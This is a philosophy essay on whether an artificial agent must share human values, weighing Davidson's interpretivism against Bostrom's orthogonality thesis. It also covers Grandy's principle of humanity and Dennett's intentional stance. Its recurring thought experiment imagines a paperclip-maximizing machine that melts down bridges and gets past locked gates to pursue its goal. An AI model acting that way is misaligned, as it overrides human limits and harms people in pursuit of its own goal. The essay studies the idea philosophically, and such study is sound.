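# Whether an AI must share human values to count as an agent

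## The question and the ideas it rests on

Whether an artificial intelligence must share human values to count as an agent is a question in the philosophy of mind, and it bears on a common argument about the dangers of AI. Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs and goals only if someone could interpret it as having them, and that this requires the interpreter and the system to agree on much of what is true and what is worth wanting. This view seems hard to reconcile with the assumption, made by many writers on AI risk, that a very intelligent machine could want almost anything.

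An imaginary machine turns all available steel into paperclips, melting down scrap, then cars, then bridges. When its furnace breaks, it repairs it, and when somebody locks the scrapyard, it finds another way in. It seems natural to say that the machine wants paperclips, but it is less clear what would justify saying so. Nobody thinks that rust wants anything, though it also spreads through all the steel it can reach, and an ordinary wire-bending machine makes paperclips without wanting them. The imaginary machine differs from both because it gets around obstacles, so "it wants paperclips" is a good guide to what it will do next. Some philosophers think this is enough to say that it wants them. Others would ask why it would want paperclips when it doesn't use them, sell them or like looking at them. Still others would look inside the machine for the part that holds the goal.

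### Agents and their attitudes

An agent, as the term is used here, is a system that acts for reasons, meaning that its beliefs and goals explain what it does. Donald Davidson (1917–2003), the American philosopher whose essay *Expressing Evaluations* supplies one half of the puzzle, gives an example in a companion essay, *The Objectivity of Values*. Davidson wants to know what the word "amygdala" means, believes that the Oxford English Dictionary will tell him, and so concludes that he should look there. The belief is false, but it explains why he looks there just as well as a true one would.

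The wanting and believing in this example are propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a proposition. A farmer can have different attitudes towards the same proposition, such as believing, hoping or dreading that it will rain. Saying that the machine wants paperclips, in the full sense, means that it has the attitude of wanting towards the proposition that there be more of them.

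The word "goal" also has a weaker sense. Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), accepts that in some sense even a thermostat has goals and representations, whether or not it has beliefs and desires. Nobody disputes that the steel-eating machine has a goal in this sense, but people disagree about whether it also has the kind that combines with beliefs to give it a reason to act.

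### Recognizing an agent and being one

How we can tell that a machine is an agent is a different question from what makes it one. People confuse the two, but for most things they have different answers. A doctor recognizes measles by the rash, but the virus makes it measles, and a patient with no rash can still have it.

What settles a person's beliefs seems, at first, to be different from how an observer could discover them. Alex Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, describes a walker who glimpses a motionless rabbit in tall grass, thinks "a rabbit", shows no sign of having seen it, and forgets it before the walk is over. The walker did believe, for a moment, that there was a rabbit ahead, but someone filming the whole walk could not have found that out. Byrne also quotes the philosopher David Lewis, whose problem was how the other facts about a person settle what that person believes and wants,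 not how an investigator might discover it.

Both questions draw on the idea of radical interpretation, which means working out a creature's beliefs, desires and meanings without knowing any of them in advance. Davidson's interpreter is like a traveller in a strange country who notices that people make the sounds "es regnet" when it is raining, and works from such observations. *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, by Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, examines a version in which the interpreter starts with far more. She knows every physical truth, and must work out from those truths alone what an arbitrary agent believes, desires and means.

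An anthropologist could treat all this as only a method. Interpretivism is the stronger view that to have beliefs and desires is to be correctly interpretable as having them. Byrne attributes the view to both Davidson and Daniel Dennett, and states it using an Ideal Interpreter, an idealized human who has the relevant evidence but does not initially know the subject's thoughts. The formula, slightly simplified, is that x believes that p if and only if such an interpreter would attribute that belief to x, and the same goes for desires. It is meant as an *a priori* truth, one that reflection can establish without experiment.

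A parallel from ethics makes interpretivism seem less strange. Many people are suspicious of the idea of moral facts that nobody could ever discover, however impartial and well informed. They might accept that a state of affairs is good if and only if an ideally impartial observer would judge it good. Interpretivism treats beliefs and desires in the same way.

Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. His example is a chess computer, which people readily describe as thinking it ought to get its queen out early. If crediting the computer with that belief best predicts its play, then on his view it has the belief, and there is no further fact to look for. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes the condition that talk of beliefs and desires must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact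 would. The wire-bending machine fails this condition because its design already explains everything it does, without any mention of what it wants.

Interpretivism thus connects the two questions. If something is an agent exactly when an interpreter could recognize it as one under ideal conditions, then any limit on what an interpreter could make sense of is also a limit on what agents there could be. Byrne points out, however, that the formula does not imply that interpretability *makes* something a believer, since neither side of an "if and only if" need be more basic than the other. The formula could hardly explain belief without presupposing it, because the interpreter has beliefs of her own.

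The argument about alien goals doesn't need that stronger claim. It needs only the half of the formula on which a system has no goals if no interpreter could find any, but Byrne mainly attacks this half. The walker had the belief, and an interpreter who knew only what the walker actually did would miss it. Byrne also considers and rejects a weaker interpretivism, on which the interpreter's verdict is sufficient for having a belief but not necessary. Someone who adopted the weaker version would have to allow that a machine might have goals that no interpreter could ever identify.

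### The orthogonality thesis

The other half of the puzzle comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom asks the reader to imagine an AI whose only basic goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, calculate digits of pi forever, or make as many paperclips as it can. He thinks such a machine would be easier to build than one with anything like human values. His general claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ..." This means that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

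An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. If the steel-eating machine has goals, making paperclips is a final goal and keeping its furnace working is an instrumental one. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Müller and Cannon describe a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where every point stands for a possible agent. *Orthogonality*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses the example of good drivers, who can steer to different destinations.

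Bostrom allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for a very complicated set of goals. A system may need a certain amount of processing power before a goal is connected to its decisions well enough to count as its own. And an intelligent mind that could modify itself, and urgently wanted to be stupid, might not stay intelligent for long. None of these exceptions rules out the paperclip maximizer. The thesis is also about what is logically possible, not about how easily engineers could give a machine whatever goal they liked or which goals real machines are likely to have.

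The orthogonality thesis matters for AI safety because it supports a premise in the argument that superintelligent machines threaten humanity's existence. Müller and Cannon observe that this conclusion does not follow merely from the prediction that such machines will exist. The argument also requires the claim that they could have goals that are bad for people, which the orthogonality thesis supplies. If great intelligence guaranteed decent goals, a superintelligence would be much less of a worry.

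### The argument

Put interpretivism next to the orthogonality thesis, add Davidson's claim about shared values, and the conflict takes five steps:

1. To have goals is to be interpretable as having them.
2. Interpretation requires broad agreement in values between the interpreter and the system.
3. So nothing has goals radically unlike human ones.
4. The orthogonality thesis says that agents with such goals are possible.
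5. So the orthogonality thesis is false, or needs restricting.

Nobody seems to have published this argument as a whole. It combines ideas from Davidson and Bostrom, and Davidson died nine years before Bostrom's paper came out.

In *Expressing Evaluations*, Davidson writes that an interpreter must match enough of the other's values with her own for their differences to be meaningful, because people can identify what someone else wants only through objects that affect them both. The essay ends by considering a creature that no one could understand, even in principle, in terms of human beliefs and values. Davidson says this would be "a creature without what we mean by 'thoughts'", rather than one with radically different thoughts. Step 3 is essentially the consequence that Hallvard Lillehammer draws in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, that there is a substantial limit on how far agents'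 desires or values can coherently conflict.

Step 3 is about *human* goals, so it follows only if the interpreter is human. Byrne's Ideal Interpreter is an idealized human being, which he considers a problem for the view because it seems to rule out by definition any believer whose language humans could not interpret. If any sort of interpreter will do, two paperclip machines might share many values and understand each other perfectly well, and step 3 would not follow.

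The argument also uses the word "values" loosely. Davidson deliberately groups desires, preferences and evaluations together, while Bostrom's thesis is only about final goals. A machine that wants steel, electricity and working furnaces agrees with steelworkers about many things, though it wants them all as means to its final goal. If such agreement is enough for interpretation, a paperclip maximizer could pass the test in step 2 and still have a final goal that no human shares.

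The argument from interpretation is nonetheless more ambitious than most objections to Bostrom. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), for instance, calls the separation of intelligence from values highly unrealistic, on the grounds that knowledge and values evolved together in living things to serve survival and growth. This objection is about how minds come to be, so someone could accept it and still agree that a paperclip-maximizing agent is logically possible, which is all that Bostrom's wording requires. If the argument from interpretation works, a highly intelligent agent with utterly alien values is not even logically possible.

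The closest published work is the philosopher David Roden's work on posthumans. In *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, he imagines "hyperplastic" agents that can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of their own structure. If one disliked its memories of the taste of milk, it would find the circuits responsible and disconnect them. Roden assumes, with Davidson, that no strict laws link physical states to mental ones. A hyperplastic agent could then never work out what a given change would do to its beliefs or desires, so talk of beliefs and desires would be useless both to it and to anyone trying to predict it. Roden still calls it an agent, even though it would be radically uninterpretable.

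Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, asks whether anyone can conceive of an agent that no one could recognize as one. He presents the problem as a debate between two sea monsters, Scylla and Charybdis. Scylla says that the concept of agency can apply to things we can't recognize as agents, and Charybdis finds this absurd. They are debating step 1, whether something could be an agent that no one could interpret as one. They don't debate step 2, because Roden's agents become impossible to interpret by rewriting themselves, whatever they value.

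Philosophers can reject the argument at different steps. Those who fully agree with Davidson accept it, and will say that the steel-eating machine either wants nothing or has more in common with people than it appears to.

Other interpretivists accept step 1 but deny that interpretation requires broad agreement in values. Under Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter should find the other largely coherent and largely right by the interpreter's own standards. Under the rival principle of humanity, the interpreter should find the other's attitudes connected to one another and to the world much as human attitudes are, even where they differ from human ones. A machine that repairs its furnace because it needs the furnace to make paperclips is easy enough to understand under the principle of humanity, even if making paperclips seems pointless.

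One could also reject step 1 and say that goals do not depend on an interpreter. On this view, goals are states inside a system that guide what it does, and they would still guide it even if nobody could ever make sense of them.

The remaining response is to grant the conclusion but deny that it makes anyone safer. Bostrom's paper leaves room for this by mentioning in passing that a cognitive system, or "more neutrally, an 'optimization process'", might be extremely intelligent and yet contain nothing that clearly corresponds to human beliefs and desires. An optimization process reliably steers the world towards some outcomes, whether or not it believes or wants anything. A defender of a restricted orthogonality thesis could drop its claim about agents and keep the same claim about such processes, and a process that reliably steers towards paperclips would still melt down the bridges.

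## Davidson's view that thought requires shared values

The best case for the claim that every agent shares human values starts from radical interpretation, in which an interpreter has to make sense of a stranger from scratch, without knowing his language. Davidson (2004) argues in *Problems of Rationality* that she can succeed only by treating the stranger's mind as broadly like her own. He also argues that this likeness is part of having a mind, so a being without it would have no beliefs or desires.

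The task is hard because evidence about what the stranger believes, what he wants or what his words mean is useless without assumptions about the other two. If he looks out of the window and says something, his remark depends on both what he believes about the weather and what his words mean. If he then picks up a coat, that depends on both what he believes and what he wants. Davidson calls this interdependence the holism of the mental, meaning that an attitude has its content only through its place among many others.

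### From preferences to meanings

Davidson starts with choices, because an observer can see what people choose more easily than what they believe. In one of his examples, a climber wants to look into the next valley. An easy mountain, K1, may or may not give her the view, and a harder one, K2, certainly will. She would most like to climb K1 and see the valley, and least like to climb K1 and see nothing, with K2 exactly halfway between. She will climb K1 if she thinks it has a better than even chance of giving her the view, and K2 if she thinks the chance is worse than even. Anyone who knows how she values the three outcomes can therefore learn something about her beliefs from the mountain she picks.

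The British philosopher Frank Ramsey had already shown how to work out both how strongly someone believes various things and how strongly they want them from a long enough list of their simple preferences ("this rather than that"). But Ramsey's method assumes that the observer knows what the options mean to the person choosing. Davidson can't assume that, since meanings are part of what the interpreter has to find out. So his interpreter records only that the stranger would rather have one sentence true than another, without understanding either sentence. Davidson also replaces Ramsey's theory, which relies on bets, with a later one by the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey, because an interpreter who doesn't yet know the stranger's language can't tell whether he takes a sentence to describe a bet.

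The interpreter first looks for the stranger's logical words. Davidson relies on the fact that someone who would be glad to learn that a sentence is true can't also be glad to learn that it is false, and that a tautology such as "it will snow tomorrow or it won't" is no news. A rational person therefore never ranks a sentence and its negation both above a tautology or both below it. Suppose the stranger has an expression, O, that joins two sentences. The interpreter checks that he is always indifferent between "S O T" and "T O S". She also checks that "S O S" behaves in his preferences like the negation of S, and that a certain longer compound behaves like a tautology whichever sentences she puts into it. Davidson concludes that O can only mean "not both". "Not both S and S" amounts to denying S, and logicians can define "and", "or" and "if" using "not both" alone.

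Jeffrey's theory now does most of the work. Its central rule concerns two sentences, A and B, that cannot both be true. Write P for how probable the agent thinks a sentence is, and D for how desirable. The desirability of "A or B" is then the average of their separate desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities:

D(A or B) = [P(A) × D(A) + P(B) × D(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Let B be the negation of A. Then "A or B" is a tautology, so its desirability is zero, and the two probabilities add up to one. As long as the agent cares at all whether A is true, rearranging the rule gives:

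P(A) = D(not-A) / [D(not-A) − D(A)]

The probability the stranger assigns to a sentence thus follows from how much he would welcome it and how much he would mind its negation. Davidson gives the example of two sentences that he might be equally pleased to hear confirmed, that there will be no nuclear war tomorrow and that he will find a quarter in the street. The news that there will be no war pleases him so little because he is already almost sure of it. To use made-up numbers, if each sentence has a desirability of 1, nuclear war has a desirability of −9,999, and a day without finding a quarter has a desirability of −0.01, the formula gives a probability of 0.9999 that there will be no war and about 0.01 that he will find a quarter.

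The interpreter next looks for what changes the probabilities that the stranger gives to sentences. If he gives a sentence a high probability when and only when it is raining near him, she guesses that it means that it is raining. Her guess gains support if a downpour in the open raises the probability to nearly 1, while drizzle seen through a dirty window raises it less. It gains more if he finds the sentence more probable whenever he accepts a second one, which she has tentatively translated as "there is a patter on the roof". By following what he counts as evidence for what, she can go on to interpret sentences about things that nobody can see. Once she understands his sentences, she also knows what he believes and wants, because she already knows which sentences he thinks probable and which he would like to be true.

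Davidson offers this procedure as an informal proof that a rational pattern of preferences, together with its causes in the world, contains enough information to determine what someone thinks and means. Nobody learns a language this way, and he doesn't suggest that anybody does. He also doesn't claim to explain the mind in entirely non-mental terms, since preferring that one sentence be true rather than another is already a propositional attitude.

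### Where the interpreter's own values come in

The interpreter relies on her own standards as soon as she translates a logical word. If the stranger accepts a compound sentence exactly when he accepts both of its halves, her best translation of the joining word is "and". This makes him a competent reasoner about "and" by her own standards, which are the only ones she has. Similarly, if she translates a sentence as "it is raining" because rain causes the stranger to accept it, she makes his beliefs about rain generally right.

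This is an application of the principle of charity, which Davidson took over from the philosophers Neil Wilson and W. V. Quine and later also called "rational accommodation". Charity here does not mean being kind to people or taking a generous view of their motives, which an interpreter can do only after she has largely understood them. The principle also allows for speakers to be wrong about many things. Davidson imagines someone who sincerely says that pollux is a dread disease and that castor cures it. The speaker could be quite wrong, but if he had no true beliefs about what diseases are, there would be no reason to think that his mistake was about a disease.

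Davidson extends the argument to values in *Expressing Evaluations* and develops it most fully in *The Interpersonal Comparison of Values* (1986). The later essay begins with two people who want to buy the same house and an owner who judges that one of them wants it more. It is hard to say what could make that judgment true. Each buyer's behaviour shows how that buyer ranks various outcomes, and even how big the gaps between them are, but it doesn't provide a common unit for comparing the two buyers. Doubling all the numbers that represent one buyer's desires would leave the predicted choices unchanged. Davidson answers that the owner needs no separate method of comparison, because she has already used her own values as a common standard in working out what each buyer wants.

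Davidson describes two pressures on anyone who attributes desires to another person. One is to find that person's desires consistent. A companion essay, *Incoherence and Irrationality*, gives the example of a tenant who prefers a large house at $1,000 a month to a medium one at $800, and the medium one to a small one at $600, because each time the saving seems too small to be worth the lost space. He also prefers the small house to the large one, because $400 is a lot of money. An interpreter who heard all three preferences would suspect that the tenant had changed his mind or that she had misunderstood the options. She might accept that he was inconsistent, but only because most of his other preferences made sense.

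The other pressure on an interpreter is towards agreement. She should presume that similar causes lead the person she is interpreting to value things much as she does, unless something overrides that presumption. Davidson insists that this presumption is a necessary condition of correct interpretation, not an empirical discovery about people or a working assumption for the sake of science.

His reason is that the interpreter describes the stranger in her own sentences. When she says that he wants to be warm, what she means depends on the part that warmth plays in her own thoughts, feelings and behaviour, so a state that fits the description must play a similar part in his. If his supposed desire for warmth grew no stronger in the cold, never led him to a fire and never made him glad of a coat, she would have no reason to call it a desire for warmth. Davidson concludes that a correct interpretation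 always leaves the two of them sharing "many strategically important beliefs and values".

The two pressures can conflict, and the interpreter then can't fully satisfy both. To make good sense of the stranger's other sentences, she may have to translate a sentence that he believes and welcomes as one that she believes and hates. Davidson therefore allows that people can disagree about values, even sharply, but he denies that they could disagree about nearly everything, because there would then be no reason to think that they had the same things in mind.

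Davidson writes that the limits on disagreement are vague, and that preferences can perhaps differ more than beliefs can from what an interpreter counts as rational. He rules out no particular desire. Disagreement about general principles of value is usually harder to make sense of than disagreement about a single act or event, and some principles matter more than others. He never lists the values that everyone must share. He comes closest in *The Objectivity of Values*, where he says that the more basic a norm is to making sense of someone, the less meaningful it is to say that we disagree with that person about it.

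In *Expressing Evaluations*, Davidson writes that creatures with thoughts, values and speech "necessarily share their leading values with us". He thinks this follows from the concepts of belief, desire and meaning. In *The Objectivity of Values*, he expects enlightened people who fully understand one another to agree on their basic values, and he says that if a disagreement about values is "not due to ignorance or confusion, the difference is not genuine". If that is right, a well-informed and clear-headed machine could not really disagree with people about whether paperclips are worth more than bridges, and anyone who thought it did would have misinterpreted it.

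In *Representation and Interpretation* (1990), Davidson writes that "what we could not interpret is not thought." The word "could" matters because people have often failed to understand one another even though both sides were thinking. Davidson retells a story from the travel writer Bruce Chatwin, in which Charles Darwin took the speech of the people of Patagonia for a series of grunts. Thomas Bridges, a missionary who worked there in the 1880s, found that the language had a complex grammar and a huge vocabulary. Darwin's failure showed only that he hadn't tried hard enough. On Davidson's view, failure to interpret something shows that it has no thoughts only if the interpreter has had all the time and observation she could use.

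### What a machine would need in order to think

The argument in the previous section supports a conclusion about *human* goals only if the interpreter is human, as Davidson says. In *Turing's Test* (1990), he writes that an artifact "thinks only if its thinking can be understood by a human interpreter." On this view, two paperclip machines that understood each other perfectly but that no human could understand would not count as thinking. Davidson takes beliefs and desires to be, by nature, states that people can interpret, so if the machines had states of some other kind, there would be no reason to call them beliefs and desires.

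That essay is about the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a computer does well if an interrogator who exchanges typed messages with it often takes it for a person. Davidson agrees with Turing that the only test for thought is whether a human interpreter can find it, but he thinks the interrogator sees too little. Sensible English on a screen shows that someone has been thinking, but the thinker could be the programmer, who may have given the machine connections between words but none between words and things in the world. To find out whether the machine means anything, the interrogator has to see it and watch how its words vary with events that both of them can observe.

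Even that isn't enough, because the speaker's past matters too. A computer with a camera and the right program might produce "That's a dog" whenever a dog walked by. But if it has had no earlier contact with dogs, Davidson sees no reason to think that it means *dog* by the word, or anything at all. He compares it to a person who learned the word from animals that look exactly like dogs but aren't, which he calls "cogs". The first time that person calls a real dog a "dog", they are mistaken, because their word applies to cogs.

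Davidson takes this requirement very far. He imagines lightning striking a rotten log in a swamp and producing, by chance, a physical duplicate of himself. The duplicate seems to recognize his friends and answers questions in what sounds like English, but Davidson holds that it has no thoughts, because none of its words or apparent memories trace back to the things they seem to be about. Many readers will find this hard to believe of something that behaves exactly like him. An interpreter who didn't know about the lightning would readily attribute thoughts to it, so Davidson needs her evidence to include its past.

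Davidson thinks it doesn't matter what a thinker is made of. He writes that if he learned Daniel Dennett was made of silicon chips, he would not change his mind about Dennett's mental powers, nor would he be greatly surprised. How a thinker came into being doesn't matter either, apart from its history of dealings with the world. Size and shape might matter, since a body very unlike a human one could make it too hard for a thinker to perceive what people perceive or to show them its feelings.

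Dennett is willing to credit a chess computer with beliefs about its queen, however, while Davidson considers it a metaphor even to say that a computer is "playing chess". He argues that a chess player must want to win, or at least understand what winning is, which requires knowing what it is to win at other things. It also needs the idea of a rule, the idea of an activity that people may pursue for its own sake, and some ability to tell which activities are games. An ordinary desire to win also competes with other desires, changes with experience and fades after enough frustration. Davidson concludes that "to have one desire, it is necessary to have many." A computer that can only produce chess moves meets none of these conditions.

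The same goes for beliefs. A computer can tell a traveller that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesday mornings, but it doesn't know this itself if it has no idea what a flight is, where Turin is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. A programmer could add those facts and, Davidson thinks, in principle everything else as well. Until the system contains much of the basic information that people have, he is willing to say that facts, strategies and even ends are *represented* in it, but not that it has them.

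An agent could have the many desires this requires without having many *final* ones, or any that people share. A paperclip maximizer would meet the requirement at least in part, since its one final goal would give it thousands of instrumental ones. But Davidson also describes ordinary desires as competing with one another and able to wear out. This counts against the maximizer, because a goal that nothing could ever outweigh or weaken would be very different. Still, he gives no argument that something must have these features to be a desire at all.

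A more basic problem with the steel-eating machine is that it never speaks. In *What Thought Requires* (2001), Davidson denies that speechless creatures have beliefs or desires, however cleverly they behave, so on his view the machine wants nothing. A fly dodges a swatter by making very fine adjustments to its wings, but it does so without thinking. To have a concept, a creature must grasp that it might have applied the concept wrongly, and Davidson thinks this idea can arise only among creatures who react to the same things and to each other. For example, two people might each hide behind a tree when they see a lion. If one of them, in poor light, reacts to a lion as he would to a gazelle, he can check his reaction against his companion's. This works only if the two are very much alike in what they notice and how they respond to it.

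Davidson concludes in *Representation and Interpretation* that there is "no certain reason in principle" why an artifact could not think, hope, desire and act like a person. In 2001 he was equally sure that no existing machine did. His general view implies that people could interpret any artifact that did think, and that it would therefore share their leading values.

### Finding shared values or bringing them along

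One worry is that the interpreter finds her own values in the stranger only because she put them there. A surveyor who measures a French field in feet learns how big the field is, but not that the French use feet. Perhaps the interpreter likewise has to start from her own values, but learns nothing from them about what the stranger cares about.

Davidson accepts much of this. He compares the sentences an interpreter uses to describe beliefs and desires with the numbers people use to record lengths. He says a mind can have beliefs and desires without containing sentences, just as a stick can have a length without containing numbers. He also accepts that an interpreter must assume that a stranger largely shares her norms before she can check whether he does. Finding the norms there, he writes, "is an artifact of interpretation, of course, and not an empirical finding." But he thinks interpretation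 differs from ordinary measurement, because everyone can agree on how numbers work and check them in public, while an interpreter would have to use her own norms to check them against somebody else's.

Davidson answers the worry in *The Interpersonal Comparison of Values*. He argues that it makes sense to suspect an interpreter of distorting a stranger's values by reading her own into them only if there is some other conception of what his values "really" are. There is such a conception of a field's area, which would be the same if no surveyor measured it, but he thinks there is none for beliefs and desires. To have a desire just is to fit, well enough, into the kind of pattern that interpreters look for, so the best interpretation is as objectively correct as anything about the mind can be. On this view, once the best interpretation gives the stranger certain values, there is no further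 question whether he really holds them, just as there is no further question whether a move that obeys all the rules of chess is legal.

This answers the worry for anyone who already accepts interpretivism. Someone who thinks that goals are states inside a system, which exist whether or not anybody could interpret them, has another conception and no reason to give it up. Even an interpretivist needs Davidson to show that the best interpretation of the stranger, which on this view settles what he values, will always find *shared* values, and this is the weakest part of the argument.

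Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, concludes that interpretation gives a direct argument for shared beliefs about the surroundings, but none for shared desires. An interpreter can match beliefs to their causes because beliefs are supposed to fit the world. If someone accepts a sentence just when the moon is full, the sentence probably means that the moon is full, and interpreter and speaker then share a belief about the moon. Desires don't follow the facts in this way, because their function is to get the world to fit them. A farmer, for example, usually wants rain most when there isn't any. Interpreters therefore work out desires indirectly, by asking what the person would have to want for his actions to make sense given his beliefs.

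Davidson's own procedure supports the objection. Suppose the steel-eating machine could talk and an interpreter applied each of Davidson's steps to it. She would find its word for "not both" and then calculate the probabilities it assigns to its sentences. She would notice that one sentence becomes probable when it sees a bridge and another when it sees a paperclip. Finally, she would work out its desires and find that it wants paperclips above everything else. The step that connects its sentences to the world uses only the probabilities, so she never has to assume that it likes what she likes. She must assume that its preferences are consistent, but a paperclip maximizer's preferences could be perfectly consistent.

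In *Expressing Evaluations*, Davidson notes that decision theories like Ramsey's restrict how preferences relate to one another but not the particular preferences themselves. In a 1980 essay, he writes that these theories require an agent to be rational "not in his particular and ultimate values" but in how those values fit with one another and with his beliefs. This is very close to Bostrom's view that a mind can reason well about means whatever its ends are.

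Davidson could reply that the interpreter should favour agreement at every stage, which counts against a translation on which a machine prizes melted bridges. But he allows other evidence to outweigh that presumption, and here the evidence would be very strong, since everything the interpreter knew about the machine's beliefs would support the translation. He could also insist that if the machine's desires were strange enough, she could no longer tell what its sentences were about. That would follow only if beliefs and their causes couldn't fix the meanings of those sentences without shared desires, and his procedure seems to show that they can.

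Robert Myers, who wrote a book about Davidson with Claudine Verheggen, defends the argument in another way. Ludwig describes him as moving from desires to *normative beliefs*, or beliefs about what there is reason to do. If these are beliefs, the usual argument for shared and mostly true beliefs should cover them too. Myers adds that people's desires respond to their normative beliefs as a whole, so people who shared those beliefs would also have roughly similar desires. For example, a chess player may want to win but have no inclination to do it by unnerving her opponents. Myers's explanation is that she believes chess is worth playing for the skills it develops, and she wouldn't develop them by unnerving people.

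Ludwig thinks that desires alone can explain the chess player. She wants to develop her skill more than she wants anything she could gain by unnerving people. She weighs the value of each possible result by how likely it is given each way of playing, and fair play has the highest expected value. Her judgment that skill is good to have expresses a desire she already has rather than producing it. Ludwig calls this a Humean view, after David Hume, and finds it in Davidson's own work, including a 1978 essay that treats value judgments as the natural way to express desires. If normative beliefs express desires, an argument about beliefs can't show that desires must be shared.

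Ludwig doubts that interpreters would have to share a speaker's normative beliefs, even if those beliefs were independent of desires. People often call something wrong because it falls under a principle, as when they condemn sticking pins in somebody because it causes needless harm. An interpreter could recognize a foreign word for "wrong" by the way it guides people's conduct, even if those people applied it under quite different principles. Ludwig also imagines sociopaths who settle on an island and run their society by sociopathic principles. Their children are sociopaths too, and over the generations the islanders lose most of their moral vocabulary. He thinks a visitor could interpret them without great difficulty, although the only normative beliefs they would share with the visitor concern prudence and good reasoning.

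The example counts strongly against the idea that an agent must share human *morality*, since sociopaths exist and other people understand them well enough to fear them. It is weaker against the claim that an agent must share human values in Davidson's broad sense, which includes every kind of wanting. The islanders presumably still like food, warmth and sleep, and dislike pain. A visitor who saw one of them come in from the cold and sit by a fire would easily understand why, whereas a paperclip maximizer would have no such comforts and would look after its furnace only for the sake of paperclips.

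## The view that coherent and understandable conduct is enough

When one of Ludwig's islanders comes in from the cold and sits by a fire, a visitor understands him partly because she likes warmth too. But she can also see that he goes straight to the fire and moves back when his sleeves start to singe, which makes sense if he wants to be warm and knows that fire burns. Some philosophers think interpretation requires only this second kind of understanding. They can accept step 1 of the argument about alien goals, that to have goals is to be interpretable as having them, but deny step 2, that interpretation requires broad agreement in values.

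Richard Grandy and Daniel Dennett hold this view most clearly. David Lewis's wording is closer to Davidson's, though he is often grouped with Grandy and Dennett.

### Grandy's principle of humanity

Grandy, an American philosopher, proposed the principle of humanity in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973). Siantonas explains in *Knowledge and Content* (2023) that Grandy thinks the main purpose of translating what people say is to predict what they will do. An interpreter can't base her predictions on the other person's beliefs and desires, because she is still trying to find those out. But she knows how her own beliefs and desires fit together, so she uses herself as a model and asks what she would think, say and do in the other person's position. If a translation connects someone's attitudes in a way "too bizarre for us to make sense of", she can predict nothing from it and should look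 for another.

Siantonas illustrates this with two dancers. One is a bridegroom who wants to dance at his wedding, though he expects to look clumsy. An interpreter who knows how much weddings matter to people will expect him to dance anyway. The other wants to dance with an abacus and believes that doing so will halve the shots on goal by Leeds United, a football club. The interpreter has no idea what he will do, because she can't tell how the belief bears on the desire, or even whether he wants Leeds to win. If she learned that he had bet heavily against Leeds, she would expect him to pick up the abacus, however silly she thought his belief.

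Grandy's own example is about a belief. Paul arrives at a party, looks at a man across the room and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." That man is drinking a martini but isn't a philosopher. Another man with a martini, out in the garden where Paul can't see him, is a philosopher. An interpreter who only tried to make Paul's remarks true would take him to mean the man in the garden and credit him with a true belief about someone he has never seen. An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity takes Paul to mean the man he is looking at and to be wrong about that man's job. In Paul's place, she could easily have made the same mistake, but she would have had no thoughts about a stranger in the garden.

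Desires can raise the same problem. Suppose Paul spends the evening next to this man, laughing at his jokes. The interpreter thinks that impressing philosophers is a waste of time, but she likes the look of the food on the table beside them. If her only aim were to interpret Paul as sharing her values, she would say he was there for the food. But he eats nothing, and when the man moves to another room, Paul follows. It makes more sense for her to conclude that Paul wants to impress him. She doesn't share this desire, but it fits what Paul believes about the man and helps her predict where Paul will go next.

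Davidson could agree about both cases. His interpreter matches remarks with their causes, and the man in front of Paul caused the remark. Siantonas also points out that Davidson already allowed for "intelligible error" in 1973, and that he came to speak of optimizing agreement instead of maximizing it. The two principles differ more clearly over large mistakes. Davidson once suggested that perhaps nobody has ever believed that the earth is flat, since people so wrong about the earth might not be thinking about it at all. Siantonas replies that the belief was not unreasonable before people had good evidence against it, and that Aristotle argued against three named philosophers who held it. An interpreter who follows Grandy can attribute a very large mistake to people if she can see how they came to make it.

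The principle of humanity has different implications for the steel-eating machine depending on what being "in its position" includes. If the interpreter imagines having the machine's camera and furnace but keeps her own desires, she will wrongly expect it to leave the bridges alone. If she also imagines wanting paperclips above everything else, she will expect it to look for steel, mend its furnace and find a way round the locked gate. Grandy's remark about bizarre translations concerns how attitudes are *connected*, which favours the second reading, on which the machine wants paperclips.

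A stricter follower of Grandy might say that human desires are also connected in ways that the machine's are not. People get bored, and a strong desire for one thing can crowd out another. A machine that never tired of paperclips would be less like a person, but it would also be easier to predict, and Grandy proposed using ourselves as a model because it helps us predict what others will do.

Grandy's principle is mainly advice about how to translate. Siantonas notes that he leaves readers to decide how far it also determines what makes a translation correct. The principle limits which agents could exist only if we add interpretivism to it, as Dennett comes close to doing.

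### Dennett's chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. From the *physical stance*, one applies the laws of nature to the computer's physical state and follows the effects through the circuits until it prints a move. This would work in principle but take an absurd amount of labour. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer won't answer because nobody has plugged it in.

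Taking the *design stance* means predicting what something will do by assuming that each part will work as its designer intended. A typist who knows nothing about the insides of a typewriter can use this stance to predict that a bell will ring near the end of the line. But by 1971 the best chess programs were already too complicated for even their designers to predict this way.

That leaves the computer's opponent with the *intentional stance*, in which she asks what the most rational move would be, given the computer's goals, the rules of chess and the information it has. The goals might include checkmate, winning pieces and defending its own, each with a certain weight. The information might include the fact that its opponent can't see four moves ahead. Her prediction can still be wrong, because she may misjudge what information the computer has, the program may have a flaw, or she may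 not be good enough at chess to find the best move. Even so, the method rules out many moves. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit.

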